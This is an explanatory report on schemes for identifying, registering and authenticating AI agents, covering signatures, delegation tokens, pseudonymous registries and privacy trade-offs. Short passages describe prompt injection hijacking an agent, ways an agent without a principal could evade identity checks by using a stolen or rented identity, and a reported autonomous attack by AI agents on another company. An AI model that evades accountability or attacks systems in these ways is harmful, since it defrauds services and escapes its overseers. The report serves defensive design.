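# Identifying, registering and authenticating AI agents: the proposals and what they would do about anonymous agents

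## What it means to identify, register and authenticate an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on other systems, for example by browsing, buying or running code. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its operator is the person or company that runs it. The two may be different, as when a traveller (the principal) uses a booking agent run by a travel firm (the operator).

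AI agents already account for a visible part of online activity. Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for websites, reported in July 2026 that more than half of internet traffic was non-human and that requests from AI agents had risen by more than 1,700% (cited in Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026). Websites, banks and cloud providers mostly designed their checks for people and companies, and they often cannot tell which agent is contacting them or whom it is acting for.

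Researchers, companies and governments have proposed ways to identify, register and authenticate AI agents. Some proposals would attach an identifier to each agent or list the agent in a register. Others would have agents sign the web requests they send, as in Web Bot Auth, or pass checks before they pay for anything. The practical questions are whether these measures would make it harder for an agent with no traceable principal to obtain accounts, money or computing power, and whether they would give criminals a new set of credentials to steal, rent or misuse.

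The proposals are easy to misread because the vocabulary is unsettled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes much of it, and according to NIST's *Glossary*, many digital-identity terms "lack a single, consistent definition". Five things in particular are often confused: having an identifier, being registered, authenticating, being authorised, and being traceable to a legal person.

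### One flight booking

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a seat from Lisbon to Oslo for no more than €300, and the agent sends a request to the airline.

The request includes an identifier, such as "agent-7f3a". NIST defines an identifier as a data object that belongs to one entity within a given context and never to any other entity there. The airline can now group this agent's requests in its logs and complain about it by name. But it has no reason yet to believe the identifier is genuine, because any attacker can mimic a string that an AI system puts in its requests (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, *IDs for AI Systems*, 2024).

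Registration means that someone else keeps a record of agent-7f3a, usually alongside its principal or operator. The airline can look up the entry and find the travel firm and a contact address. The entry's reliability depends on what the registrar checked before making it. If the register accepts whatever people type into a form, its entries are unverified claims. The lookup also doesn't show that this request came from the agent in the entry, because an impostor could have copied the identifier.

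Authentication guards against copied identifiers by requiring the agent to prove that it holds a secret that goes with the identifier. A NIST definition in the Digital Government Hub's glossary describes a claimant who "proves possession and control of one or more authenticators". This covers control of a key or a device, but not the holder's intentions. Authentication is an even weaker guide to future actions when the holder is an AI agent. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

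The airline may be certain that it is dealing with agent-7f3a and still not know whether the agent may spend the traveller's money. Authorisation determines what the agent may do, such as buy one seat on this route for up to €300 until Friday. The traveller's grant of this limited authority is a delegation. An agent that buys a business-class seat for €1,900 has exceeded its authority, even if it authenticated correctly. It is legally unclear who should bear the cost. According to *AI Identity*, no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents by April 2026, and the EU's AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate.

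Now suppose the payment was fraudulent and the airline wants its money back. It needs to find a person or company that a court can reach, and an identifier, a register entry and a valid signature may not lead to one. Anyone can generate a key in under a second, register it under an invented name and sign every request correctly. Traceability requires somebody to check the identity of the principal or operator against outside evidence. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Choong and colleagues, 2025) calls this step identity proofing. An applicant gives evidence to a credential provider, which then asserts the applicant's identity at a stated level of assurance.

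An action can also be traceable when the agent has no identity of its own. If the traveller gives the agent her airline password, the airline sees a customer it knows and can find, and no sign that software made the booking. NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* describes this kind of credential sharing as common and objects to it because nobody can then tell whether the person or the agent acted. The post recommends giving agents their own identifiers and credentials and binding these to the user or system that operates them.

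### Signatures and bearer tokens

The simplest credential to give an agent is a bearer token, a string of characters that works for anyone who has a copy. Many of the keys that software uses to call online services are bearer tokens. The agent sends the token with each request, so every system that handles the request receives a working copy. NIST adds that people often leave these tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that the tokens do not prove who is presenting them.

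A digital signature lets the agent prove that it holds a secret without sending it. The agent has two matching keys, which are made up of numbers. It keeps the signing key secret and publishes the public key, perhaps in a register. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, the public key might be the pair 33 and 3, and the signing key 7. To sign the number 2, the agent raises it to the 7th power to get 128, then divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature. To check it, the airline raises 29 to the 3rd power to get 24,389, then divides by 33. The remainder is 2, which matches the number the agent claimed to have signed. Anyone can work out the signing key when the numbers are this small, but real RSA keys typically have more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the signing key from the public key on an ordinary computer.

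In practice, the software condenses the whole request into a fixed-length number, called a hash, and signs the hash. If somebody alters the fare from €300 to €3,000 along the way, the hash changes and the airline's check fails.

An eavesdropper who captures a bearer token can make any request the token permits, while one who captures a signed request can resend only that request. To guard against this, designers usually include the time, the addressee and a one-off number in the signed text. Some schemes combine tokens and signatures, so that a token is valid only if the agent signs each request with a matching key. NIST says that one of these, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, can mitigate many cases of token theft.

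Signatures also fail when a thief copies the signing key, because he can then sign exactly as the agent does. An attacker who hijacks the agent with hostile text on a web page (prompt injection) doesn't need a copy, because the agent signs for him. A valid signature also identifies only a key, so finding the person behind it requires a register entry that somebody has checked.

### KYC, revocation and mass registration

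Know your customer (KYC) checks are how banks and some other firms establish who a customer is. The rules tie transactions to identifiable persons so that investigators can detect money laundering and fraud. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses them as the model for connecting agents to humans. "Know your agent" (KYA) extends the idea to establishing which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. KYC is selective even for people. Hadfield and colleagues observe that a person needs identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They also think that extending KYC across the whole economy would be onerous and hard to do effectively. KYC is also weak against account lending, because most of the checking happens when the account opens.

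Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires so that others stop accepting it. A revoked key still produces signatures that pass the check, so the airline has to find out about the revocation separately, either by asking the issuer each time or by downloading a list. Alternatively, the issuer can hand out credentials that last a few minutes and stop renewing them. A revocation may also apply to only one service. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. One forum can revoke the agent's token, but the agent can still sign up with other services. An identifier that works across services would at least let all of them report the same agent to the company running it, which could shut it down if it responds to the reports.

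In mass registration, which security researchers call a Sybil attack, one party obtains many identities to escape limits or bans. If the airline offers ten promotional seats at one per customer, a reseller with five hundred registered agents can take all ten. If it bans agent-7f3a, the operator can return as agent-7f3b. Arbel and colleagues write that starting a new copy of a model is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one. The number is rhetorical, but copying a model does seem much easier. The usual defence is to tie each identity to something scarce, such as a verified person, a fee or a physical chip. Fees and chips make extra identities more expensive but don't prevent an operator from getting them.

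### Why agents are harder to identify than people or companies

A person has one body that lasts for decades, and a border guard can compare it with a photograph. Companies split and merge, but slowly, and their filings record the changes. But an operator can copy an AI agent in moments, fork it into versions that develop separately, or merge it with another. Hadfield and colleagues want an identity system to work for agents that exist "for 20 milliseconds or 20 years" and to track their genealogy.

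The flight booking might involve several agents. The one the traveller spoke to could start a helper to search fares, another to compare baggage rules and another to pay, each running for a few seconds and perhaps on a different company's model. It isn't obvious which of them is agent-7f3a. Chan and colleagues attach identifiers to instances, meaning roughly one user's chat session, and on their definition even regenerating an answer creates a new instance. Arbel and colleagues list six difficulties: swarms, cooperation between different models, copying, short lifespans, the gradual replacement of an agent's parts, and the fact that nobody can read an agent's goals from its internal workings. Many agents also lack lasting memory between interactions, which, as *AI Identity* points out, leaves nothing stable to anchor a continuous identity to.

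Cryptography does not prevent the copying, because a signing key stored as a file is as easy to duplicate as the agent that uses it, and two copies with the same key produce equally valid signatures. *AI Identity* concludes that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without binding it to hardware, for example by keeping the key in a chip that won't release it. The airline then recognises the machine, but the operator may run a different agent on it tomorrow.

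*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a credential cannot be based on an application's name alone. It calls for a record of the instance, its operator, the human or process that authorised it, its tools, and the scope and duration of its authority, along with enough evidence to reconstruct its actions later.

Another response is to aim only at finding the responsible human. It then hardly matters whether seventeen copies of a model are one agent or seventeen, as long as all of them can be traced to the same principal. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identity. They contrast it with "thick" identity, which would sort AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law could penalize the agent itself where no human could reasonably have prevented the harm. They report that scholars have begun to propose schemes for thin identity but that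 there has been little progress on thick identity. Their own solution is a new kind of company, with disclosed human owners and AI managers, that acts only through a secure digital certificate. Hadfield and colleagues are cautious about giving agents this sort of legal personhood, partly because owners might use it to offload their own liability.

### Three situations

The easiest case is an honest agent acting for a known principal. The traveller wants the airline to recognise her agent, the airline wants the sale, and the remaining work is largely engineering: separate credentials, tight spending limits and no shared passwords. The US government's project on agent identity starts with this case. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, limits the project's first stage to agents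 inside enterprises and excludes "external agents from untrusted sources". It leaves open how to handle revocation and what would count as strong authentication for an agent. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for super intelligence, replaces "AI" in the title), was still soliciting comments in November 2026.

A fraudster can hide his link to an agent by running it on his own computer and registering it under a false name, or by paying someone with a clean record to register it for him. Chan and colleagues compare lending an identity in this way to buying alcohol for minors. They suppose that some people would refuse because the borrower could ruin their reputation, but they expect the practice to be difficult to track. Arbel and colleagues argue that anyone who might be liable for an agent's mistakes, criminal or not, has a reason to prefer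 that its actions be hard to trace.

Hadfield and colleagues raise the possibility that AIs with no human principal to direct them might try to run themselves on poorly monitored infrastructure. OpenAI's agents came close to this in July 2026, when they autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face, although investigators eventually traced the attack to OpenAI. If an agent had no operator, investigators would have nobody to find. An identity check can help against such an agent only in advance, when a bank or cloud provider refuses any agent that cannot show it has a principal. The obvious way around the check is to steal or rent a real person's identity, and the bank could not then distinguish the agent from a fraudster's or an honest customer's.

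### Five questions to put to any scheme

How much a given scheme helps in these situations depends mostly on the answers to five questions.

1. **Who must take part?** A voluntary scheme attracts operators who want recognition, such as the travel firm. The fraudster joins only if the airline, his bank or the law leaves him no way round it.

2. **What does the scheme tie the identity to?** It could be a model, a running copy, a key, a machine, a company or a verified person. Only a company or a verified person gives a court someone to summon.

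3. **What happens to an agent without an identity?** The airline might refuse it, slow it down or treat it like any other visitor. Chan and colleagues recommend that services still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with a cap on how many requests they can make. That is kinder to people who run their own software, and it leaves anonymous agents a way in.

4. **How many identities can one party get?** Where the answer is "as many as it likes", bans and per-customer limits mean little, however good the cryptography.

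5. **What does a thief gain?** A stolen token that expires in five minutes and buys one seat is a nuisance. A stolen signing key that many services trust, and that nobody has noticed is missing, gives the thief the reputation of the agent's principal, and leaves the principal to explain what the agent appears to have done.

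## IDs for AI systems and signed delegation: the research proposals of 2024 and 2025

Two research papers underlie much of the later work on agent identity. In June 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed an ID for each running copy of an AI system. In January 2025, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by South, Marro and colleagues, extended existing website login standards so that a person could sign a limited grant of authority to an agent. The proposals complement each other, and Chan is an author of both. Both papers present designs rather than experiments. The 2024 paper relies on hypothetical cases, and the 2025 paper leaves the testing of some important parts to later work.

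### What an ID contains

Chan and colleagues describe an ID as a container for an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string for one instance of an AI system. The attributes are any facts about the instance that could help someone decide how to deal with it. They compare an ID to an aircraft's tail number, which a regulator can use to look up that plane's incident and maintenance history.

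They chose the instance over the model because two instances of the same model can behave very differently. A user may have given one of them harmful instructions, or an attacker may have hijacked only one session. In their sample implementation, the identifier has two parts separated by a colon, one shared by every instance of the system and one unique to the instance. The booking agent from the last section might be "farefinder-2:7f3a".

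Assigning IDs is harder when sessions can be reopened or copied. If a user reopens a saved session, the authors suggest that the operator keep the old ID, because the session's history still affects its behaviour. If a user splits a session into two branches, each branch gets its own ID with a link back to the common ancestor. A user can avoid these links by pasting an old session's contents into a new one. The authors think catching this could require more invasive monitoring, which perhaps only high-stakes uses would justify.

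The attributes could include past incidents, test results, the instructions the instance is running under, or the IDs of other agents it has created. For a first version, the authors suggest only a system card (the developer's description of the system and its risks), a database of incidents involving the system, and links to ancestor and descendant instances. They would consider adding the user's name only in high-stakes settings, such as when a company connects an AI system to critical infrastructure, and perhaps only government authorities would then see it. An investigator could therefore use the basic ID to find the operator, who may not know who the user is.

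### Issuing and checking an ID

The operator issues the ID and sends it with each request the agent makes, and the airline or shop that receives the request checks it. The encryption that already protects web traffic guards against alteration on the way, and the operator's digital signature guards against forgery in the name of a reputable operator. Copying a genuine ID and attaching it to another agent is harder to prevent, because the copy still has a valid signature. The proposed solution is to bind the ID cryptographically to the agent's output, so that nobody can move it to another message. South and colleagues note that any change to the output, even a harmless one, then invalidates the signature.

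A successful check shows that a particular operator attached this ID to this output, but the information in the ID may still be wrong. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI, which had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the system card. They also set aside the question of whether a service should trust the operator. That is a large omission in the case of fraud, because a fraudster who runs his own agent would in effect be vouching for himself.

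A small registry along these lines exists as a prototype. *AICID* (2026) describes a system that gives each AI contributor to scientific work a number, such as AICID-5282-9748-4313-4513, and a public profile. The minimum record holds the agent's name and type, its base model, its human operator and its published work. A journal could ask for the number at submission and look it up. But the minimum record contains no public key, so a journal relying on it couldn't detect a copied number. Chan and colleagues made the same complaint about ORCID, the numbering system for human researchers.

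### Why anyone would show an ID

Users have little reason to show an ID unless someone asks for it, so Chan and colleagues look to services and governments to create demand for IDs. A website could let an agent skip its CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep software out) if the agent shows an ID. Governments could require banks to request IDs before agents make large transactions. Chan and colleagues cite HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, as a precedent. No central authority enforced it, but browsers warned people about sites that lacked it, and it gradually became the norm.

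They would push hardest for IDs where agents can affect the world most. Their examples are large financial transactions, including share trades, and services that contact people, such as phone networks, messaging and crowdwork platforms. An agent that can hire or persuade humans can get them to do things it can't do itself. Elsewhere, the burden on users and the risk to their privacy may outweigh the benefit. The authors are also unsure about the wider social effects and recommend only "limited experimentation".

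One of the paper's scenarios concerns scam calls. A user starts an agent, which creates several sub-agents, perhaps through different operators, and tells each to phone victims. The phone company records every call with the sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the original agent and then, through the operator's logs, to the user. The paper concedes that the police could have asked internet providers to trace the IP addresses, so in this case the ID may only save time. It also concedes that the scammer could choose an operator that doesn't issue IDs, or run the agents himself. To stop those calls, the phone company would have to refuse to connect any agent without an ID.

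IDs could also lead police to accuse an innocent user if an attacker's agent can pass as that user's. The user may not have the money or expertise to show that the ID system failed, so the authors don't want investigators to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

### From login standards to delegation tokens

An ID helps the airline tell which agent is calling, but not what the user has allowed it to do. South and colleagues start from OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give one app access to their account in another. In their example, a traveller lets a calendar service read her itinerary from an airline. The service receives a token that opens the itinerary, so she doesn't have to share her airline password. OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth, adds a token with information about the user. When someone signs in to a shop with a Google account, Google is the OpenID provider.

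The proposal adds the agent to this arrangement. The user logs in to her OpenID provider. She then registers the agent there, or the company that supplies the agent does so in the background. She issues a delegation token, and the agent presents three tokens to the services it uses.

| Token | Who issues it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | The OpenID provider | The provider vouches for this user's account, as in an everyday login |
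| Agent-ID token | The OpenID provider | The provider has this agent on record, perhaps with details of its abilities and limits |
| Delegation token | The user, who signs it | This user gave this agent certain powers for a certain time |

The delegation token refers to the other two tokens, for example by including a hash of each. If somebody tries to use it with a different agent's token, the hash won't match.

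### A $200 purchase

Suppose that a customer, Maria, lets an agent spend up to $200 at one bookshop before Sunday. South and colleagues describe a similar case, with approved websites, spending limits and an expiry date, though without these figures. Maria's delegation token names the shop, the permitted action, the limit and the deadline. It also gives an address where the shop can find out whether she has cancelled it. When the agent tries to buy $140 of books, the shop runs four checks:

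1. It checks the provider's signature on Maria's ID token.
2. It checks that the provider properly issued the agent-ID token.
3. It checks Maria's signature on the delegation token, and compares the hashes inside with the other two tokens.
4. It reads the terms, and finds that this is the right shop, the purchase is under $200, Sunday hasn't come and Maria hasn't cancelled.

The shop should also make the agent prove that it holds a secret matching its agent-ID token. Otherwise all three tokens are bearer tokens. South and colleagues suggest reusing the identifier and shared secret that OAuth already gives to apps. A later proposal, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), advises against shared secrets for agents because automated systems are more likely to expose them. It recommends methods based on signing keys instead.

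On Saturday the agent returns for another $90 of books. Every signature is still valid and $90 is under the $200 limit, but the purchase would bring the total to $230. The shop catches this only if it has kept a running total. If Maria had approved two shops with the same token, the agent could spend $400 between them even if each shop kept an accurate total. Someone who sees the purchases at both shops, such as her bank, would have to keep the combined total. Payment companies have their own signed spending permissions, called mandates, which are covered in the section on payments.

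A signed limit may also help the principal in court. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be liable for an agent's act, even one they never agreed to, if a reasonable outsider would have thought it authorised. It is unclear how courts will apply this to AI agents, but a shop that has read a $200 limit would probably find it hard to argue that a $230 purchase looked authorised.

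How much the chain proves depends partly on who signs it. Most people don't have a signing key, so Maria's phone, her OpenID provider or the agent company would probably have to sign for her. South and colleagues suggest that model companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could act as OpenID providers, with no change to what the user sees. This would be convenient, but a single company might then run the agent, vouch for the user and hold the key that authorises the spending.

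The other is the quality of the user's identity. The proposal allows the chain to end at an email account or at a more robust form of identity. If the provider has verified only an email address, the shop can confirm that the agent is linked to that address, but not who is behind it.

### Turning instructions into limits

South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as files and websites, from limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report". They would enforce resource limits strictly and treat task instructions as guidance, because ordinary software can keep a folder read-only but can't easily judge whether a report is the one the user wanted. The user writes the limits in plain language, a language model translates them into formal rules, and the user reviews the result. In their example, a user lets an agent work in the directories for "projectAlpha" but not in the financial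 folders, and the model produces a rule that excludes "financials2023".

If an attacker later hijacks the agent, it still can't open the excluded folder. The weak point is translating the instruction into a rule. The model may misread the instruction, an attacker may use prompt injection to get a looser rule, and the user may approve the rule without reading it. The paper leaves open how reliable the translation is.

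The limits also have to hold when one agent hands work to another. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* would require services to check every link in the chain, and would forbid an agent to pass on more authority than it has. These rules aren't enough for a case in O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That?*, where a bank's planning agent may read liquidity projections and assigns the charts to one agent and the text to another. The charting agent doesn't need raw account data and the writing agent doesn't need the liquidity model, but both may receive more than they need. The rules won't prevent this if the planning agent may itself read the material, so permissions also have to be narrowed to fit each task.

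### Linking an agent to a legal person

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, separate an agent's ID from its link to a legal person, which they call identity binding. This means authenticating a person or company and then connecting that identity to an agent or its actions, as a registry connects a number plate to a driver. The binding can cover several parties, such as the employee who uses an agent, the manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them both.

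Binding need not make anyone's name public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it for legal action, as internet providers can in criminal investigations. Alternatively, the agent could show only that some real person is responsible for it. This is a useful addition to the 2024 proposal because it separates proof that somebody is responsible from disclosure of that person's name, and a shop may want either or both.

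The paper expresses less confidence in certificates that vouch for an agent's properties, such as how it handles sensitive data. It cites TRUSTe, a firm that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the sites TRUSTe certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it didn't. A register of agents could have the same problem if careless registrars attract the operators who most need a seal of approval.

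### The surveillance objection

A personal agent may hold information about its user's illnesses, travel plans, finances and love life. To certify that the agent is safe, an issuer might want to inspect its instructions, memory and current task, which would reveal much of this information. The issuer that everybody has to accept may well be a government. Under an authoritarian one, the ID system could become a central record of what each citizen had asked an agent to do. On this view, only agents run by businesses and governments should need full IDs. A personal agent would show a user account and perhaps a model version, and a court could order disclosure of the rest after a crime.

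The basic ID proposed in 2024 avoids the worst of this, since it contains neither the user's name nor a record of conversations. But Chan and colleagues concede that some uses would need more information. In one of their scenarios, an auditor reads an agent's whole interaction history to certify that nobody has hijacked it. They also expect pressure to attach more information over time, and they worry that governments could force operators to reveal users. A trusted intermediary would keep names away from shops and websites, but this protection depends on the courts that supervise the intermediary, so it would work poorly for people living under authoritarian governments.

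Delegation tokens create a similar problem at the OpenID provider, which takes part in every login and can see which services a person's agents visit. South and colleagues call this a potential "single point of surveillance". Pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, which give each service a different name for the same agent, would make it harder for services to link their records, but the provider would still see the visits. They also consider verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that the user or agent can show directly to a service, revealing only the facts it needs. No central provider has to handle each check, so none automatically gets a log. But developers would have to rebuild features that OpenID Connect already has, including revocation.

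Exempting personal agents would protect privacy better than any of these, but it would leave a large loophole, because a fraudster could describe his agent as personal. Even when less data is collected, the shared identifier that helps services report a misbehaving agent also lets them track an innocent user, much as a cookie does. Confining IDs to payments and phone calls, as Chan and colleagues recommend, limits the tracking but doesn't end it.

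### Prototypes and criticisms since 2025

Developers have built parts of the delegation design. *Position*, the conference version of the delegation paper (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), describes a growing set of prototypes. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting models to tools and data. The prototypes mostly handle authentication and simple permissions, with little work on robust agent identifiers. They also often rely on the user to approve access once in a browser, which may not scale as agents use more tools.

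In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a report for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) judges that OAuth works well inside one organisation, for example when a company's agents use the company's own tools. It may fall short when agents cross between organisations, work while the user is away or serve several people at once. South also expects users to face thousands of permission requests and start approving them by reflex. That would especially weaken signed delegation, whose value depends on users intending to grant the permissions they sign for.

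*AI Identity* traces these difficulties to OAuth's assumptions that a human is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from one app to one server. Without changes to OAuth, agents either impersonate the user by reusing her token or use keys that grant far too much access. "On-behalf-of" tokens fix the impersonation by naming the user and the agent in separate fields. To get one, the agent sends its own credential and the user's token to an authorisation server. This is close to what South and colleagues wanted, except that the server issues the token and the user doesn't have to sign it.

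*Binding Agent ID* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that keys guarantee neither the operator's physical identity nor that the agent is running the code it should be. The paper presents a prototype that combines a biometric check, identity records on a blockchain and a cryptographic proof that a particular program produced a result. This would make it harder to swap the code behind a trusted identity. It wouldn't show that the unaltered program obeys its user, and a person who rents out their identity could presumably also complete the biometric check for the renter.

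### What happens to an agent that declines

Both designs are voluntary until a bank, a phone company or a legislature requires the credential. The 2024 ID is tied to an instance of an AI system, while the delegation token is tied to a user's account. The token comes closer to identifying a person whom a court could summon, if someone has checked who holds the account.

Neither design limits how many identities one party can get. Each new chat creates a new instance with its own ID, so a service that bans an ID blocks only one conversation. With delegation, the limit depends on the OpenID provider, and many people have several email accounts. Automatic registration makes this worse. South criticises the method MCP adopted, which lets any program register and obtain credentials, for producing large numbers of anonymous clients.

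A thief who steals Maria's delegation token and whatever secret the shop asks for can spend at most what remains of her $200, at one bookshop, until Sunday. Stealing her OpenID account would give the thief far more power, because whoever controls it can register a new agent and, if the provider signs on her behalf, grant it new powers. IDs carry a different risk. Chan and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that leaked logs of an agent's activity would help attackers choose valuable targets and find the websites those targets visit, where the attackers could plant hostile text.

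Both designs are weakest in how they treat agents without credentials. If services follow the 2024 paper's general advice and admit these agents but cap their requests, an operator could get around the cap by dividing the work among many copies, unless the service can tell that the copies belong together. Chan and colleagues also worry that agents with IDs may come to deal mainly with each other, which would leave everyone else little choice but to get one. The phone company that refuses to connect an agent without an ID would be a much stronger barrier than a cap, but its refusal is hard to reconcile with the general advice to admit such agents.

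In the delegation design, an agent without a token can still search the web, which needs no authorisation. It can't use Maria's account through the interfaces the shop provides for software, but it can open the shop's website in a browser and type in her password, as a person would. South notes that agents working this way bypass the authorisation controls on software interfaces. The shop then has to work out that its visitor is software, and Chan and colleagues say that CAPTCHAs tend to be unreliable.

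An agent with no principal could therefore pass as a human customer by presenting no token. Or it could open an account with a provider that asks only for an email address, and sign a valid delegation to itself. A shop could stop this by requiring a token from a provider that has checked its users' identities. The agent would then need a real person's account, stolen or rented.

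## Pseudonymous registration through a third party: a design from August 2026

A registry could check who is behind each agent, not just an email address. But if it passed the name to every shop, it would create a new record of what people buy. On 27 August 2026, Hadfield and colleagues published a design meant to avoid this. An agent registers with a third party and names its principal. Shops see only a pseudonym, which the registry can trace to the principal if something goes wrong.

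The design came from a two-day workshop that Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, held that month with the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. The 25 participants came from universities, AI companies, standards and regulatory bodies, and industry. Their article describes an architecture, not a working system, and does not name a registry to run it. The authors think adoption could begin without new laws or a new government body, because existing and proposed standards cover most of the parts, such as verifiable claims about an agent and narrow, revocable delegation.

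The paper compares the pseudonym to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets the authorities find the owner. Unlike a car, which shows everyone the same plate, the agent would show each shop a different pseudonym. The paper calls this a pairwise pseudonymous identifier because each one belongs to a pair, the agent and the shop.

### How one agent gets two identifiers

Hadfield and colleagues don't give a formula, but login providers already issue identifiers of this kind to people. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0*, the specification behind many "sign in with" buttons, lets a provider show every website the same identifier for a user or show each website a different one. For the second option it offers this example:

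identifier = SHA-256(sector identifier || local account ID || salt)

The sector identifier is normally the website's host name. The local account ID is the provider's own record number for the user, and the salt is a string the provider keeps secret. The two bars mean the provider joins the pieces end to end. SHA-256 is a hash function that produces a 64-character code. The same input always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the code to the input.

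A registry could use the same method for agents. Suppose it lists Maria's agent as 7f3a, and the agent buys a novel from a bookshop and medicine from a pharmacy. The identifiers below are invented and shortened.

| Shop | What the registry hashes | What the shop sees |
|---|---|---|
| Bookshop | bookshop.example + 7f3a + salt | 5c1e…09ab |
| Pharmacy | pharmacy.example + 7f3a + salt | e274…b3d0 |

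When the agent returns a week later, the bookshop sees 5c1e…09ab again, so it can keep an order history or enforce a ban. If the two shops compare their customer lists, they find no match.

The method depends on the salt. A record number of four characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, has only 65,536 possible values. Without the salt, the bookshop could hash its own name with each of them until it got 5c1e…09ab, which would take a laptop less than a second. It could then hash that record number with the pharmacy's name to find out what the pharmacy calls the same agent. A long random salt leaves too many possibilities to try.

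The formula is only an example, and the standard also suggests encrypting the same text or storing a random code for each pair. In *Core 8.1*, a proposal to revise that part of the standard, Dzhuvinov reports that developers were copying the examples literally and suggests pointing them to HMAC, an established way to combine a secret with a hash. A registry for agents would probably benefit from following his advice.

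### Who can still link the purchases

The registry holds the salt and the record numbers, so it can link all of an agent's identifiers. Tracing would be impossible without this ability. But anyone who steals that information, or forces the registry to hand it over, can link the identifiers too.

A company with many websites can link more of an agent's activity than the table suggests, because the OpenID standard allows a group of sites under common control to share one sector identifier. If the same company owns the bookshop and the pharmacy, both may see the same code for Maria's agent.

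Even unrelated shops can often match customers by delivery address or card number. If the agent uses the same signing key everywhere to prove that each identifier is its own, the shops can also match it by its public key. To prevent this, the agent would need a separate key for each shop.

Separate identifiers also make it harder to warn others. If the agent cheats the bookshop, the bookshop can't usefully tell the pharmacy to look out for 5c1e…09ab. It has to complain to the registry, and the design doesn't specify whether the registry should suspend the agent or alert other shops. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) instead gives each agent one permanent identifier across a federation of registries. If agents showed it everywhere, shops could easily share warnings, but the tracking problem would return. Drake's proposal is an individual's experimental draft at the Internet Engineering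 Task Force, which develops internet standards, and no working group there had adopted it by late October 2026.

### The agent profile

A shop can learn very little from an identifier alone, so the agent would also register a profile. Hadfield and colleagues expect the contents to differ between industries but want some parts to be standard, including a "bill of materials" that lists the models the agent uses, the tests done on those models or on the agent, and the company that provides the agent. The profile would also name the principal, set out what the agent may do and who approved it, and leave room for details such as the agent's purpose.

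For Maria's agent, the profile might name a model and a supplier, give Maria's full name, and record her permission to spend $200 on books before Sunday. The pseudonym would be pointless if every shop could read all of that, so the design would let agents permit a shop to query particular parts. Even seemingly harmless parts may reveal Maria's identity, though, because an unusual combination of models and purposes could let two shops recognise the same agent.

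Each business or site decides how much to check. A bookshop selling a paperback could ignore identity. A forum might only confirm that the identifier exists, while a bank might ask for proof of authority or the principal's name before moving a large sum. Hadfield and colleagues think requirements should be stricter for opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials.

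Confirming that an identifier exists is a weak check, because it doesn't catch copied identifiers. It also doesn't show how carefully the registry verifies identities. A registry that has examined Maria's passport and one that has only sent her an email can both truthfully reply that the identifier exists. The reply would be much more useful if it included a level of assurance, as NIST's identity guidelines require of credential providers, but the design doesn't include one.

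### Who keeps the names

A neutral third party would hold the most sensitive data in escrow. This data could include the principal's details, the profile and the links between identifiers. Like the trusted intermediary in the last section, the third party would disclose some or all of it only if the agent had caused harm, and only after due process of law.

SpruceID's *Who Sent This Agent?*, adapted from a talk at the same workshop, discusses in more detail who could do this job. It suggests "identity trusts", which could be banks, fiduciaries or independent organisations. They would issue agents' credentials, keep the link to the person, and disclose it in response to a lawful request, much as banks do with customers' details. A government agency that both issued the credentials and ran the system for processing them could see every transaction the agents made. SpruceID sells digital identity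 systems to governments, so it has a commercial interest in somebody building this, but the case for separating issuing from processing seems sound to me.

The conditions for disclosure need more work. Hadfield and colleagues also write that shops and third parties could trace an agent by sending requests to the registry "as necessary". Maria has little privacy if a shop can get her name just by asking. Requiring a court order would give her more, but few bookshops will go to court over $140. A fraudster could take $140 from each of a thousand shops, and each shop would see a small loss and a different identifier. Only the registry could tell that the same person caused all the losses, and it would need permission to check.

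### Forks, clones and mergers

The workshop's architecture has no procedure for agents that people copy, split or merge. The simplest approach would be for copies to share the original's identifier. If Maria's agent makes three copies to compare prices, all four can still be traced to Maria. But the bookshop can't tell which of them placed an order, and it can't ban one without banning the others.

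Alternatively, each copy could register separately, with a link to its parent. The registry would have to be very fast, because an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds would usually be gone before a message from Europe could reach a server in America and return. The operator could reserve a batch of identifiers in advance, but the registry would then depend on the operator to report honestly which copy used each identifier.

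If Maria's agent merges with her employer's, the registry could list Maria and her employer as principals, but somebody would have to decide whose permissions the merged agent keeps and who is liable for its mistakes.

If a thief copies Maria's agent along with its keys, the registry will trace the thief's purchases to Maria. SpruceID warns that a legitimate agent, a stolen credential and a convincing clone can look similar from outside when an agent consists of parts from several companies.

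### Personhood credentials

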